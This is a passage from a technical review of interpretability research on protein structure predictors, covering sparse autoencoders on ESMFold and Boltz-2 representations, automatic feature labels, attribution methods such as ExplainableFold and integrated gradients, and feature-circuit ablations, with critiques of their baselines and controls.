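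Hinjos and Urcelay steered the smallest ESM-2 to write new sequences, then used ESMFold to check their structures. For each of four motifs, they fixed the feature that best detected it at a high value. Only helices became consistently more common. The zinc finger feature was the best detector, with an F1 of 0.907, but steering with it never produced a zinc finger. Their explanation is that the other motifs, unlike helices, need distant residues to match, which is hard to arrange one residue at a time. Jedryszek and colleagues gave a similar explanation for strands in Boltz-1. The steering method also rewrote whole sequences and generally made them fold less well, so the failures may partly reflect how it generated the sequences.

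## Sparse autoencoders trained on the single and pair representations

ESM-2 has only residue vectors, so every feature of an SAE trained on it describes a residue. When a trunk also has a pair state, researchers have to choose what a feature should describe. Liu and colleagues trained dictionaries on ESMFold's pair vectors, so each pair feature describes one ordered pair of residues. PairSAE, by Migliorini and colleagues, instead gives each residue one set of features and reconstructs the vector for a pair from the features of its two residues. They applied PairSAE to Boltz-2, a successor to Boltz-1 that also predicts how strongly a small molecule binds to a protein.

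| | ESMFold, single state | ESMFold, pair state | PairSAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1,024 numbers for a residue | 128 numbers for an ordered pair | 384 single-state numbers for a token, plus a 128-number summary of its pair vectors |
| Location | Blocks 0, 12, 24, 36 and 47 | The same five blocks | Layers 33 and 64, third recycling step |
| Features per dictionary | 8,192 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
| Active at once | 16 per residue | 16 per pair | A limit shared across each batch |
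| Training data | 95 million vectors from 500,000 proteins | 4.8 million vectors from 967 proteins | 40,000 protein–ligand complexes |

*Model Card for Boltz-1 SAEs* describes SAEs for Boltz-1's Pairformer that keep 256 of 2,048 features active at once, which is far less sparse than 16 of 8,192. *bish-bash-fold* applies SAEs to the diffusion modules of AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2.

### How well the ESMFold dictionaries fit

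The single-state dictionaries recovered 86–90% of the variance in held-out vectors with 16 active features, depending on the block, and 97–99% with 128. Liu and colleagues preferred the sparser setting because its features are easier to interpret.

They report no such figure for the pair dictionaries. The closest substitute is a linear probe for distance, which had an R² of 0.64 at block 24 and 0.69 at block 47 on the pair features, compared with 0.62 and 0.67 on the raw pair vectors. The features therefore keep the information about distance that a linear probe can find. The small improvement doesn't mean that they contain more information than the raw vectors, because the encoder is nonlinear, so a linear probe on its output can fit relations that a linear probe on the raw vectors cannot. It is unknown how much of the other information in the pair vectors the features preserve.

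The pair dictionaries also treat $z_{ij}$ and $z_{ji}$ as unrelated examples, so one contact can activate different features in its two directions, and a count of contact features may include the same relation twice. Khire and colleagues joined the two vectors in their distance probes.

Many features appear to be unused. The five single-state dictionaries have room for 40,960 features and the five pair dictionaries for 20,480, but Liu and colleagues labelled only 5,595 "alive" features in the single-state dictionaries and 2,972 in the pair dictionaries, about 14% of each total. That leaves an average of about 1,120 single-state features per block, only slightly more than the 1,024 entries in the vector. An SAE is supposed to find many more concepts than the vector has entries, and these dictionaries may not have done so.

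Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar problem in AlphaFold 3, where 72% of features trained on the Pairformer's single state never activated. They traced it to the average activation vector μ. A feature with encoder direction w gives a vector x the score

$$w\cdot x = w\cdot\mu + w\cdot(x-\mu).$$

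If μ is large compared with the variation around it, the first term determines the score, and a feature that points away from μ can never activate. In AlphaFold 3, μ was about 15 times as large as the typical variation. Subtracting μ before training reduced the share of features that were dead at the start of training from 98% to under 5%.

Liu and colleagues already subtract the mean and periodically restart dead features, so a large mean probably isn't the cause of the missing features in ESMFold. Simon and colleagues found a second cause in some models. Most of the variation lies along a few directions, and only features aligned with those directions ever rank among the top k. Measuring how many directions the trunk's states vary along would show whether this explains the missing features in ESMFold.

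A large mean also weakens another of Liu and colleagues' checks. They trained the single-state dictionaries on runs with one recycle but the pair dictionaries on runs with three. To justify this, they report that after one recycle the single state has a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with its final value. But if the mean μ were 15 times the typical variation, even the vectors of two unrelated residues would have a cosine similarity of about 0.996. Their comparison of active features is more informative, because the sets active after one recycle and after three had an overlap of 0.87 to 0.98, which is high enough for most purposes.

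### Automatic labels

Liu and colleagues used a reasoning language model to name the features. For a single-state feature, the prompt listed ten residues that activated the feature strongly, with each residue's amino acid, secondary structure, solvent exposure, number of contacts and database annotations. For a pair feature, the prompt gave statistics on the pairs that activated it, such as their median distance and separation along the chain, followed by five examples. The language model returned a label of a few words and a category.

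This method classified 91% of pair features as geometric, compared with 57% of single-state features. Liu and colleagues conclude that the pair state computes geometry while the single state carries information from ESM-2 about individual residues. The percentages exclude features in categories that fit neither side clearly, such as secondary structure and functional sites. Geometric features make up about 80% of all labelled pair features and 36% of all labelled single-state features.

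The prompts may have influenced this result. Most of the statistics in a pair prompt are geometric, so the language model had mainly geometry to base a label on. Liu and colleagues tested the wording by swapping the questions used for pair and single-state features. The geometric share rose to 99% for pair features and fell to 32% for single-state features, which rules out a simple effect of the question. But each feature kept its original evidence, so the test cannot show whether the evidence affected the labels. The test also used fewer features (906 pair and 662 single-state, down from 2,622 and 3,498). A better control would be to describe randomly chosen pairs in the same format and count how many get geometric labels.

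Liu and colleagues also compared the labels with measurements. For each single-state feature, they calculated purity, the share of its top residues that belong to the most common amino-acid type. Purity predicted whether the language model had labelled the feature as an amino-acid detector, with an AUROC of 0.85. They say purity was withheld from the prompt, but the prompt gave the amino acid of all ten examples, so the language model could estimate purity. The check therefore shows that the language model used its evidence sensibly, but does not independently confirm the labels.

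For pair features, they ran a stronger test using the proteins' coordinates. They grouped features by label and trained a probe on each group to detect pairing between strands and contact between residues four places apart in a helix. The table gives AUROC at block 24.

| Features in the probe | Strand pairing | Helix contact |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as strand or sheet | 0.938 | 0.839 |
| Labelled as helix | 0.737 | 0.989 |
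| Labelled as general contact | 0.829 | 0.943 |
| Random group of the same size | 0.675 | 0.665 |
| All features | 0.965 | 0.992 |

The strand and helix features were each better at detecting the relation named in their labels, so the labels are informative about geometry. The labels were less specific at block 47, where strand features detected helix contacts (0.900) almost as well as strand pairing (0.932).

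Labels of functional sites need a different control because many sites occur only on certain amino acids. For example, one kind of glycosylation attaches a sugar to asparagine. The single-state feature that best detected glycosylation sites had an AUROC of 0.950, but this fell to 0.563 when Liu and colleagues compared only residues of the same type within the same protein, because the feature mostly detected asparagine. When they also used this stricter comparison to choose the feature, they found one that scored 0.782.

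On a panel of proteins linked to brain disease, Liu and colleagues' trunk features located active sites with an AUROC of 0.899 where ESMFold was confident. They scored higher than Simon and Zou's ESM-2 features (0.650) and distance from the protein's centre (0.825), but lower than evolutionary conservation (0.927), a standard measure that needs no structure predictor.

### What the trunk features add to ESM-2

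Liu and colleagues also tested which properties the trunk features predict better than ESM-2 does. They fitted a logistic regression to ESM-2's last-layer vectors, then refitted it with trunk features added. For relations between two residues, the ESM-2 inputs were both residues' vectors and their entry-by-entry product. The table gives AUROC on held-out proteins. A ladder is a run of consecutive paired residues between two strands.

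| Target | ESM-2 alone | With trunk features | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residue contact | 0.636 | 0.954 | +0.318 |
| Ladder continuation | 0.644 | 0.853 | +0.209 |
| Strand orientation | 0.873 | 0.959 | +0.086 |
| Metal binding | 0.978 | 0.992 | +0.014 |
| Strand | 0.961 | 0.969 | +0.008 |
| Active site | 0.978 | 0.984 | +0.006 |
| Ligand binding | 0.923 | 0.924 | +0.001 |
| Burial | 0.827 | 0.827 | −0.000 |

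Adding shuffled trunk features changed the scores by at most 0.010, so all three relational gains are well above chance. Liu and colleagues conclude that the trunk adds information about relations between residues, while ESM-2 already contains what a probe needs to predict properties of single residues.

The contact gain probably overstates what the trunk adds, because the baseline of 0.636 is a poor estimate of the contact information in ESM-2. Thorstenson's average of ten attention heads in the same model predicted contacts far better than chance, but Liu and colleagues did not include attention in their baseline. If adding it raised the baseline to 0.90, for instance, the gain would fall from 0.318 to 0.054.

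The baseline should include ESM-2's attention if the aim is to find information that ESMFold represents and ESM-2 does not. If the aim is to find out what the trunk computes from its input, the baseline should use only the residue vectors, because by default the trunk receives nothing else from ESM-2. The probe should then be at least as capable as seq2pair, the trunk's own way of comparing two residues, and this one is not. Training a seq2pair step with a linear layer on top would show how much of the gain comes from one simple comparison of two residues and how much requires the rest of the trunk.

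The separation between two residues along the chain is another likely source of the gain. The pair state starts with an embedding of this separation, but the ESM-2 probe does not receive it directly. It helps predict contacts if the sample includes near neighbours, which count as contacts whatever the fold.

The same problem affects strand orientation, even though Liu and colleagues matched the two classes for distance in space. Two strands joined by a short loop must run in opposite directions, because the chain needs more residues to get back to the start of a parallel strand. A small separation in sequence therefore suggests an antiparallel pair. Giving both probes the sequence separation would remove the advantage for every relational target.

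The lack of gain on single-residue properties is also less certain than it appears. The baseline already scored above 0.96 for metal binding, active sites and strands, which left little room for improvement. Burial had more room, with a baseline score of 0.827, but its lack of gain conflicts with another result in the same paper. The trunk's burial detector had an AUROC of 0.95 in the comparison within amino-acid types. Adding the trunk features to a probe should therefore have raised the burial score, unless the two tests define burial differently or the larger probe failed to use the features well.

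### Predicting the quality of a fold

The trunk features can also predict how accurate ESMFold's structure will be. Liu and colleagues used ridge regression on the features to predict each residue's pLDDT (confidence) and lDDT (accuracy), with data from 70,859 residues in 452 proteins. On unseen proteins, R² for confidence rose from 0.61 at block 0 to 0.84 at block 47, and R² for accuracy rose from 0.48 to 0.60. At block 24, R² was 0.73 for confidence and 0.56 for accuracy, compared with 0.17 and 0.08 for a baseline that used only the magnitude of the state.

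Late features predict pLDDT, as expected, since ESMFold computes pLDDT from the trunk's output. Predicting accuracy would be more useful, but pLDDT already predicts it fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72. The features would be valuable if they identified errors that pLDDT misses. One could test this by checking whether adding the features improves a model that predicts accuracy from pLDDT alone.

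There is also no ESM-2 baseline. The score of 0.48 at the first block suggests that much of the signal is available before most of the trunk has run. Features for buried cores and buried strands were associated with accurate residues, while features for exposed, flexible and terminal regions were associated with inaccurate ones. Predictors generally do worse on flexible loops and chain ends, so a probe that used only burial and position in the chain might recover part of the result.

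### How PairSAE summarises the pair state

For a protein of 300 residues, a dictionary over pairs with 16 active features per pair produces 1.44 million feature activations for a researcher to examine. PairSAE avoids this by giving features only to tokens. Migliorini and colleagues first compress the pair state into a short vector for each token, using N-mode singular value decomposition (SVD).

For a complex of N tokens, place the vectors $z_{i1}, z_{i2}, \dots, z_{iN}$ end to end in row i of a matrix M. Each row then has 128N numbers and describes how token i relates to every other token. The decomposition

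$$M = U\Sigma V^{\top}$$

finds the main patterns of variation among the rows. The columns of U are in order of importance, and row i of U gives token i's position along each pattern. Migliorini and colleagues keep the first 64 columns. They do the same for the vectors that end at token i, which gives a second matrix $U'$, and join the two rows into a summary $m_i$ of 128 numbers. The encoder combines this with the single state:

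$$h_i = \mathrm{BatchTopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(E\,[s_i\,;\,m_i] + b_{\text{enc}})\big).$$

BatchTopK limits the number of active features over a whole batch, so some tokens can have more than others. Two decoders then use the same features:

$$\hat s_i = D\,h_i + b_s, \qquad \hat z_{ij} = R\,h_i + C\,h_j + b_z.$$

R holds each feature's contribution when its token comes first in the pair, and C its contribution when the token comes second. Leaving out a term that revives dead features, the training loss is

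$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \Big( \lVert s_i-\hat s_i\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_j \lVert z_{ij}-\hat z_{ij}\rVert^2 \Big).$$

The factor 1/N keeps the pair state from dominating the loss just because it has more vectors. Migliorini and colleagues also sum the errors over three nested dictionaries, as in a Matryoshka SAE, and use only one j for each i to save computation.

The summary can show that tokens 5 and 9 relate to the rest of the complex in similar ways, but not whether those relations are contacts, long distances or something else. U depends only on $MM^{\top}$, whose entries are dot products between rows of M. Rotating every pair vector in the same way leaves those dot products, and therefore U, unchanged. The encoder has to get the kind of relation from the single state.

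The summaries are also hard to compare between proteins, for several reasons:

- The sign of each column is arbitrary. If a column of U is a valid solution, its negative is too, and the software may return either. A residue could have the value 0.1 in one complex and −0.1 in a nearly identical one, and a feature that needs a positive value would activate in only one of them.
- The order of the columns is unstable. If two patterns are almost equally important, a small change in the complex can swap or mix them.
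- The size of the entries depends on N. Each column has length 1, so a typical entry is about 0.1 with 100 tokens and 0.05 with 400.

The small entries of the summary $m_i$ may also have little influence on PairSAE. Migliorini and colleagues join $s_i$ and $m_i$ before normalising the result. For a complex of 400 tokens, if the entries of $s_i$ were about 1 in size, $m_i$ would make up less than 0.1% of the combined vector's squared length. The encoder can learn larger weights to compensate, but this would help little because the signs of the entries are arbitrary. PairSAE may therefore rely mostly on the single state. Training it without $m_i$ would test this, but Migliorini and colleagues report no such version. The average of each token's pair vectors might be a better summary, since its 128 entries would mean the same thing in every protein.

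### What an additive decoder cannot represent

The decoder has a more basic limit, because it builds each pair vector by adding a term for one token to a term for the other. Write $r_i = R h_i$ and $c_j = C h_j$. For any four tokens,

$$\hat z_{14} + \hat z_{23} = r_1 + c_4 + r_2 + c_3 + 2b_z = \hat z_{13} + \hat z_{24}.$$

Suppose that one direction in the pair state has the value 1 for residues in contact and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that residues 1 and 4 are in contact, as are 2 and 3, but 1 and 3 are not, and neither are 2 and 4. The values for the two contacts should sum to 2 and those for the two non-contacts to 0, but the decoder forces the two sums to be equal. The least-squares fit gives all four pairs the value 0.5, so it does not distinguish contacts from non-contacts.

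Ordinary protein structures have this pattern. In the hairpin SWTWENGKWTWK, residue 2 faces residue 11 and residue 5 faces residue 8. An additive decoder cannot represent these two pairings without giving equal weight to the pairings 2–8 and 5–11. The same limitation applies to contacts along a helix.

A larger dictionary would not help, because whatever the features are, the best additive approximation to a full table of pair vectors is the average of row i plus the average of column j, minus the overall average. That approximation can show how many contacts a residue has, but not which residues it touches.

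Khire and colleagues used multidimensional scaling to turn distances into coordinates. This method removes the part of each squared distance that is a sum of one term per residue, then recovers the structure from the remaining dot product. If pair vectors encoded squared distances, an additive decoder would keep only the part that the method removes, losing the dot product that determines the fold. For points spread evenly through a ball, a rough model of a compact protein, only two-ninths of the variance in squared distance is additive.

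Pair vectors also contain additive information, such as the amino-acid types of the two residues, and PairSAE can represent that well. The balance between the two kinds is unknown because Migliorini and colleagues report no reconstruction scores. Nobody would need to train an SAE to find out, since subtracting the row and column averages from stored pair states would show how much variance no additive decoder can explain. Adding a product term to the decoder would remove the restriction:

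$$\hat z_{ij} = R h_i + C h_j + P\big((A h_i)\odot(B h_j)\big) + b_z.$$

This is close to what seq2pair does in ESMFold, and it would keep one set of features per token. Liu and colleagues' pair dictionaries don't have the problem, because they decode each pair vector from its own features.

### Annotations and binding affinity

Migliorini and colleagues tested PairSAE on PLINDER, a collection of protein–ligand complexes. For each UniProt annotation, they chose the best feature and activation threshold using complexes outside the test set, then calculated F1 on the 5,120 test complexes. They calculated recall both per token and per complex, for the same reason that Simon and Zou calculated it per domain. The table gives the percentage of annotations with an F1 of at least 0.5.

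| Units tested | Recall per token | Recall per complex |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the last layer of ESM-2 (650 million parameters) | 0.8% | 19.7% |
| PairSAE, layer 33 | 29.1% | 53.2% |
| PairSAE, layer 64 | 24.0% | 49.6% |

One feature from layer 33 or 64 recognised disulfide bonds with a per-token F1 of 0.79, and another recognised protease active sites with an F1 of 0.93. These scores show that some features match known annotations, but the comparison with ESM-2 isn't a fair test of PairSAE because the two sides differ in the model, the use of an SAE, and the number of candidates. The last layer of this ESM-2 has 1,280 neurons, while PairSAE has 16,384 features. Setting thresholds in steps of 0.1 also favours features that are usually zero over neurons, whose useful values may all fall within one step. Hinjos and Urcelay found that neurons did about as well as SAE features when measured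 by AUROC, which needs no threshold.

Better baselines would be the neurons of Boltz-2's own single state, an ordinary SAE on that state, and an SAE of the same size on ESM-2. The ordinary SAE matters most, because beating it would be evidence that the pair information improves the features. Migliorini and colleagues also chose the test complexes at random. Structure databases contain many versions of well-studied proteins such as HIV protease, so a high score can come from recognising a protein family that also appears in the training data.

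Migliorini and colleagues then used the features to predict Boltz-2's binding affinity. They took each feature's highest activation in each complex and fitted a LASSO regression, a linear model with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. They trained it on 980 complexes and tested it on a separate benchmark, PoseBusters. With 291 features from layer 64, R² was 0.816 on the training complexes and 0.528 on the test complexes. For layer 33, the values were 0.770 and 0.367. The layer 64 model predicted the ranking of the test complexes better than their exact affinities, with a rank correlation of 0.805. They attribute part of the drop in R² to the training set, which has few complexes with high affinity.

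The target is Boltz-2's predicted affinity, not a measured one, so the result concerns what the model has computed. It still needs a baseline for ligand size, because larger molecules often bind more strongly and a feature's highest activation tends to be higher when taken over more atoms. Most of the ten most influential features at each layer were active on ligands, which is consistent with either a chemical signal or an effect of size. One layer-33 feature linked to low affinity was active in complexes where Boltz-2 had placed the ligand away from the protein, so it may detect failed docking.

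All these experiments ran Boltz-2 without an alignment to save computation. Migliorini and colleagues found that leaving out the alignment substantially changed the model's affinity predictions. It may also have changed the pair states, because the MSA module in Boltz-1 supplies most of the distance information within a chain, according to *How Do Co-folding Models Organize Structural Information?*. PairSAE's features could therefore look different in normal use, with an alignment. Migliorini and colleagues had reported the same numbers in a 2025 workshop version and planned to repeat the work with alignments.

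### From correlations to interventions

The labels, the gain over ESM-2, the prediction of fold quality and all of PairSAE's results are correlational. They show which properties accompany a feature, but not whether the predictor uses it. Liu and colleagues did remove features during ESMFold runs, mainly to test the links they had found between features using gradients. They report that the predicted structure stayed consistent when they removed any single feature, which suggests that influence on the output is spread across many features. Migliorini and colleagues did not change any features and left steering to future work.

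Steering with SAE features has worked in a related model. In *FoldSAE*, Szymczak, Zarzecki and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on the residue vectors from one block of RFdiffusion, which generates new protein backbones rather than predicting the structure of a given sequence. They multiplied features associated with helices by 1 + λ and features associated with the absence of helices by 1 − λ. The share of helix in the generated backbones rose steadily with λ, though fewer designs were usable once λ exceeded 0.4. They chose the features with a linear classifier, so steering along the classifier's own direction might have worked as well.

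A similar experiment could test Liu and colleagues' pair features. Lu and colleagues produced hairpins in helical proteins by shifting selected pair vectors along the direction of a distance probe. One could instead activate strand-pairing features in the same vectors, changing them by the same amount, and compare how many hairpins form with the numbers produced by the probe direction and by randomly chosen features.

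## Tracing predictions and features back to their inputs

Attribution means trying to work out which inputs or earlier internal states account for a particular output of a network. It starts from the output and works backward, usually by giving each input a score, whereas a patching experiment changes a state and follows the effects forward. Occlusion methods hide one input at a time and record how much the output changes. Gradient methods estimate how strongly the output responds to a small change in each input, which takes far fewer runs than occlusion. Both methods normally require the output to be a single number.

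### Choosing an output to explain

Tracing a prediction back to its inputs requires expressing the prediction as a single number. A language model already gives each possible next word a score, but a predicted structure is a set of coordinates. The coordinates of one atom are unsuitable because they change when the whole protein rotates. Researchers therefore have to choose how to reduce the structure to a number, and their choice affects which inputs look important.

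Suppose a change to one residue destroys a 12-residue hairpin in a protein of 300 residues. The distance between two facing residues in the hairpin may change a great deal, but TM-score averages over all residues, so it falls by only about 0.04 even if all 12 end up far from where they were. A change at the hinge between two equal domains can instead lower the TM-score towards 0.5 while every distance within each domain stays the same. The model's confidence score, pLDDT, may hardly change in either case because it concerns local distances. The activation of a sparse autoencoder feature is another possible output to explain, but the explanation is less informative if the feature's label is less accurate.

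TM-score also needs a reference structure. Comparing the new prediction with the model's original one measures how much the prediction changed, while comparing it with the experimental structure measures how accurate it is. If the original prediction was wrong, a change that corrects it lowers the first score and raises the second.

In *Quantifying the Role of OpenFold Components in Protein Structure Prediction*, Hayes and Krishnan (2025) measured accuracy against experimental structures. For 154 proteins, they set one of the two states that enter OpenFold's structure module to zero. Accuracy fell sharply without the pair state. Without the MSA representation, which supplies the single state, accuracy fell only a little for most proteins, though the loss tended to be larger for longer ones (Spearman ρ = 0.46). These results are better evidence that the structure module depends mainly on the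 pair state than Lu and colleagues' finding that rescaling the single state made no difference. The size of the loss without the pair state is harder to interpret, because a pair state of zeros is unlike anything the module received in training.

Hayes and Krishnan also skipped components in all 48 blocks. Skipping triangle attention had little effect on most proteins, and skipping triangle multiplication had a large effect on only some, but skipping both led to poor accuracy. Each operation can apparently compensate for the other, so removing them one at a time understates how much the network's accuracy depends on them. Residues can be redundant in the same way, since a fold may survive losing any one contact but not survive losing ten.

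### Searching for sets of residues

Tan and Zhang (2023), in *ExplainableFold*, dealt with redundancy by searching for sets of residues. They looked for two sets in each protein:

- The necessary set is the smallest set of residues whose deletion changes the predicted fold.
- The sufficient set is the smallest set that preserves the fold when every other residue is deleted.

The fold counted as changed if the TM-score between the new and original predictions was 0.5 or less. Deleting a residue here means replacing it with the symbol for an unknown amino acid, so the chain keeps its length.

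A 300-residue protein has 2³⁰⁰ possible sets, far too many to try. Tan and Zhang instead gave each residue a number $m_i$ between 0 and 1, where 0 keeps the residue and 1 deletes it, and adjusted these numbers by gradient descent through the whole network. For the necessary set they minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(\mathrm{TM}(S, S^*) - 0.5 + 0.2\big) + \lambda \sum_i m_i .$$

S is the original prediction and S* is the new one. LeakyReLU leaves positive values unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.1, so the first term pushes the TM-score down strongly until it reaches 0.3 and weakly after that. The second term penalises deletions. For the sufficient set, both terms change direction, so the optimiser deletes as many residues as it can while holding the TM-score near 0.7. After optimisation, Tan and Zhang deleted every residue with $m_i$ above 0.5.

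The experiments ran AlphaFold 2's weights in OpenFold on CASP14 targets, with proteins longer than 384 residues cut into chunks. Each protein took about five hours. The comparison sets were either random residues or the residues most conserved in the alignment. The success rate is the share of proteins in which deleting the necessary set changed the fold, or keeping only the sufficient set preserved it.

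| Set | Chosen by | Share of residues | Average TM-score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Random choice | 33% | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| Necessary | Conservation | 33% | 0.77 | 0.16 |
| Necessary | ExplainableFold | 31% | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| Sufficient | Random choice | 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Sufficient | Conservation | 51% | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Sufficient | ExplainableFold | 49% | 0.65 | 0.76 |

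In the random baseline, deleting a third of the residues rarely changed the fold, so AlphaFold 2 tolerates a lot of missing sequence. ExplainableFold did much better than either baseline. Tan and Zhang don't give the number of proteins, but their residue counts and average length imply about 50, so the necessary sets worked for about 20 proteins and the conserved residues for about 8.

This is a weak test of the explanations, because Tan and Zhang judged ExplainableFold by the same TM-score it had optimised, in the same model, while the baselines never had access to the model. Even so, the necessary sets failed to change the fold in 60% of proteins. These sets are also unlikely to be the smallest possible. With λ at 0.00001, restoring a residue improves the loss only if it raises the TM-score by less than about 0.0001, so the loss does little to push the optimiser to restore residues it didn't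 need to delete.

Some of a set's effect may also come from outside the network, in the database search that builds the alignment. Tan and Zhang kept the alignment fixed for 100 steps at a time and then searched for related sequences again, three times in all. While the alignment is fixed, AlphaFold 2 can still infer a deleted residue from the protein's relatives. In the example they plot, the TM-score changed sharply whenever they recomputed the alignment.

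### Substitutions

In the substitution version, the optimiser can replace each residue with any other amino acid. Radical substitutions are the smallest set of replacements that changes the fold, and conservative substitutions are the largest set that preserves it. Tan and Zhang counted how often each amino acid replaced each of the others across all the proteins. For example, alanine became arginine 19 times in the conservative results, and the proteins contained 782 alanines, so the exchangeability is 19/782 = 0.024.

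They compared these values with three older indicators of which amino acids can safely replace each other. The correlation with Epstein's measure (size and polarity) was 0.494 for conservative substitutions and 0.388 for radical ones. It was 0.796 and 0.602 with Miyata's measure (volume and polarity), and 0.405 and 0.382 with one based on evolutionary data. The three indicators correlate with one another at only 0.438 to 0.578, so the agreement with Miyata's measure looks strong.

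In the counts behind the correlations, glycine, tryptophan and cysteine were the three most common replacements in both the conservative and the radical results. Tryptophan also replaced serine more often than any other amino acid did in both, although serine is one of the smallest amino acids and tryptophan the largest. The same substitution can be harmless at one position and disruptive at another, but this pattern suggests that the optimiser is biased towards certain amino acids whatever its goal. It is hard to see how such counts could agree so well with a measure based on volume.

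### Earlier and later attribution work

Linder, Chen and colleagues (2020) developed Scrambler networks, which learn the smallest set of features that preserves or disrupts a sequence model's prediction. *Interpreting Neural Networks for Biological Sequences by Learning Stochastic Masks* (2022) argues for learned masks because methods that score features separately handle non-linear interactions poorly. Slides from the University of Washington (2021) describe applying a Scrambler to trRosetta, a structure predictor older than AlphaFold 2, to score the importance of positions in both the sequence and the alignment. That application came before ExplainableFold, which Tan and Zhang describe as the first machine-learning method for understanding structure predictions. ExplainableFold was new in working on AlphaFold 2 and in using the similarity of whole structures as the output.

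Later work on residues has added less. Hayes and Krishnan cite a 2025 framework by Sibli and colleagues that applies SHAP to AlphaFold 2. SHAP scores an input by its average effect when added to many combinations of the other inputs, which partly accounts for redundancy. *Explaining Protein Folding Networks Using Integrated Gradients and Attention Mechanisms* (Myana and Jha, 2025) proposes gradient and attention methods for AlphaFold and ColabFold, but its abstract reports no findings about either model.

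Other researchers study what internal features depend on, rather than what the final structure depends on. *bish-bash-fold* classifies features in the diffusion modules of AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2 by how they respond when part of the input is removed. Some depend on the alignment, some appear only without it, some depend on the sequence, and some are active regardless. Liu and colleagues use integrated gradients to trace features in ESMFold's trunk back to features in earlier blocks.

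### Integrated gradients

The gradient of an output with respect to an input is the slope of the output as that input changes. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution, notes that a plain gradient fails when the output has levelled off. For example, if a feature rises with an input up to 1 and then stays constant, the slope at an input of 4 is zero, even though removing the input would switch the feature off.

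Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the slope along a straight path from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt .$$

Suppose two upstream features have activations of 2 and 3, and a downstream feature's activation is their product, 6. With both features at zero as the baseline, the path passes through the points (2t, 3t) as t goes from 0 to 1. The slope with respect to the first feature is 3t, which averages 1.5, so that feature's score is 2 × 1.5 = 3. The slope with respect to the second is 2t, which averages 1, so its score is 3 × 1 = 3. The scores add up to 6, the full change in the downstream activation. Multiplying each activation by the slope at the end of the path would give 6 and 6, which counts the effect twice.

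The method needs inputs that can vary continuously. Amino-acid sequences are discrete, so researchers usually apply it to the network's embeddings, according to *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models* (2025). ESMFold's trunk uses attention and layer normalisation, which the same review cautions can make gradient attributions unreliable in transformers.

### A feature circuit in ESMFold

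Liu and colleagues calculated scores between their features at successive sampled blocks, such as 12 and 24. The procedure is the same for any pair of blocks:

1. Encode the state at the source block as a vector of feature activations, z.
2. Scale all the activations by t, decode them, and put the result in place of the original state.
3. Run ESMFold to the destination block and encode its state with that block's dictionary.
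4. Compute the gradient of each destination feature with respect to each source feature, average it over t from 0 to 1, and multiply by the source feature's activation.

In symbols, the edge from source feature i to destination feature j is

$$E_{ij} = z_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial z^{\text{dst}}_j(t z)}{\partial z_i}\,dt .$$

An edge's source and destination can each be in the single or pair track, so there are four kinds of edge. The table shows each kind's share of the total attribution.

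| From | To | Share of all attribution | Share of what reaches the destination track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | Pair | 31.8% | About a third |
| Pair | Pair | 65.2% | About two-thirds |
| Single | Single | 2.8% | About 94% |
| Pair | Single | About 0.2% | About 6% |

Features for hydrophobic amino acids and buried cores contributed most to the attribution from the single track to the pair track. Liu and colleagues conclude that information flows mainly from sequence to geometry, with only weak feedback. Lu and colleagues' experiments support this direction of flow, since removing the pair track's influence on attention had little effect on transplanted hairpins.

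The 6% is a share of the attribution that reaches the single features, which received only 3% of the total. The pair features may have received the other 97% largely because there are many more pairs than residues to sum over. That would distort comparisons between the single and pair features as destinations, but not comparisons between sources for the same destination.

The one-third share also compares effects measured in separate runs, which need not add up to the effect of scaling both tracks together. Runs for single-to-pair edges scale only the single features, and runs for pair-to-pair edges scale only the pair features. If scaling up the single features adds 2 to a destination feature and scaling up the pair features adds 4, the single track's share is a third, even if scaling both from zero would add 5 or 10. The pair state at block 12 also contains information that earlier blocks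 added from the single state. The edges from block 12 to block 24 attribute this information to the pair track, so they understate how much originally came from the single track.

The dictionaries create another difficulty because they keep only the 16 strongest features at each position. A destination feature can jump from zero to a positive activation when it enters the top 16, and gradients don't capture that jump. If a feature enters at 3 and then rises smoothly to 5, the attribution scores account for only 2 of the 5. Taking gradients of the destination features' values before applying the top-16 rule would avoid this, but Liu and colleagues' formula uses the final activations.

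### Testing the edges by ablation

Liu and colleagues tested whether the edges reflect real effects by removing a source feature wherever it was active during an ordinary run of ESMFold and measuring the change in its destination feature. The removal changed the state by only 5.4% of its length, so it should not have pushed the network far outside its usual range.

They compared removing the source feature with two controls. The first was a change of the same size. Removing the source feature changed the destination feature 56.6 times as much as this control did in the single track, and 31.7 times as much in the pair track. The second control also matched how closely the change aligned with the direction the destination dictionary uses to detect its feature. Against this control, the ratios fell to 1.42 (95% confidence interval 1.38–1.47) in the single track and 1.64 (1.58–1.70) in the pair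 track.

The drop from 56.6 to 1.42 matters because a vector written at block 12 is still present at block 24 unless something cancels it. If the vector points along the destination feature's direction, it will affect that feature even if the blocks in between don't use it. The second control accounts for this, and it produced about 70% of the full effect (1/1.42). Most of the effect of a typical single-track edge could therefore come from a vector persisting through the trunk. The remaining 30% is better evidence that the blocks use one feature to compute another.

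The effect was also inconsistent across cases. Removing the source feature had a larger effect than the stricter control in 62% of 1,063 single-track cases and 88% of 1,129 pair-track cases, so the evidence is considerably stronger for the pair track. Removing it also changed the predicted distances more than the matched control did, 3.70 times as much for single features and 1.81 times as much for pair features.

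These two tests cover only edges within a track. The stricter control can't be applied directly to edges between tracks, because single and pair vectors differ in length and so don't share directions. The edges behind the one-third and 6% shares therefore have no comparable check. An alternative would be to test whether removing single-track features with strong edges to a pair feature changes it more than removing those with weak edges.

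### Whether the edges are biochemically plausible

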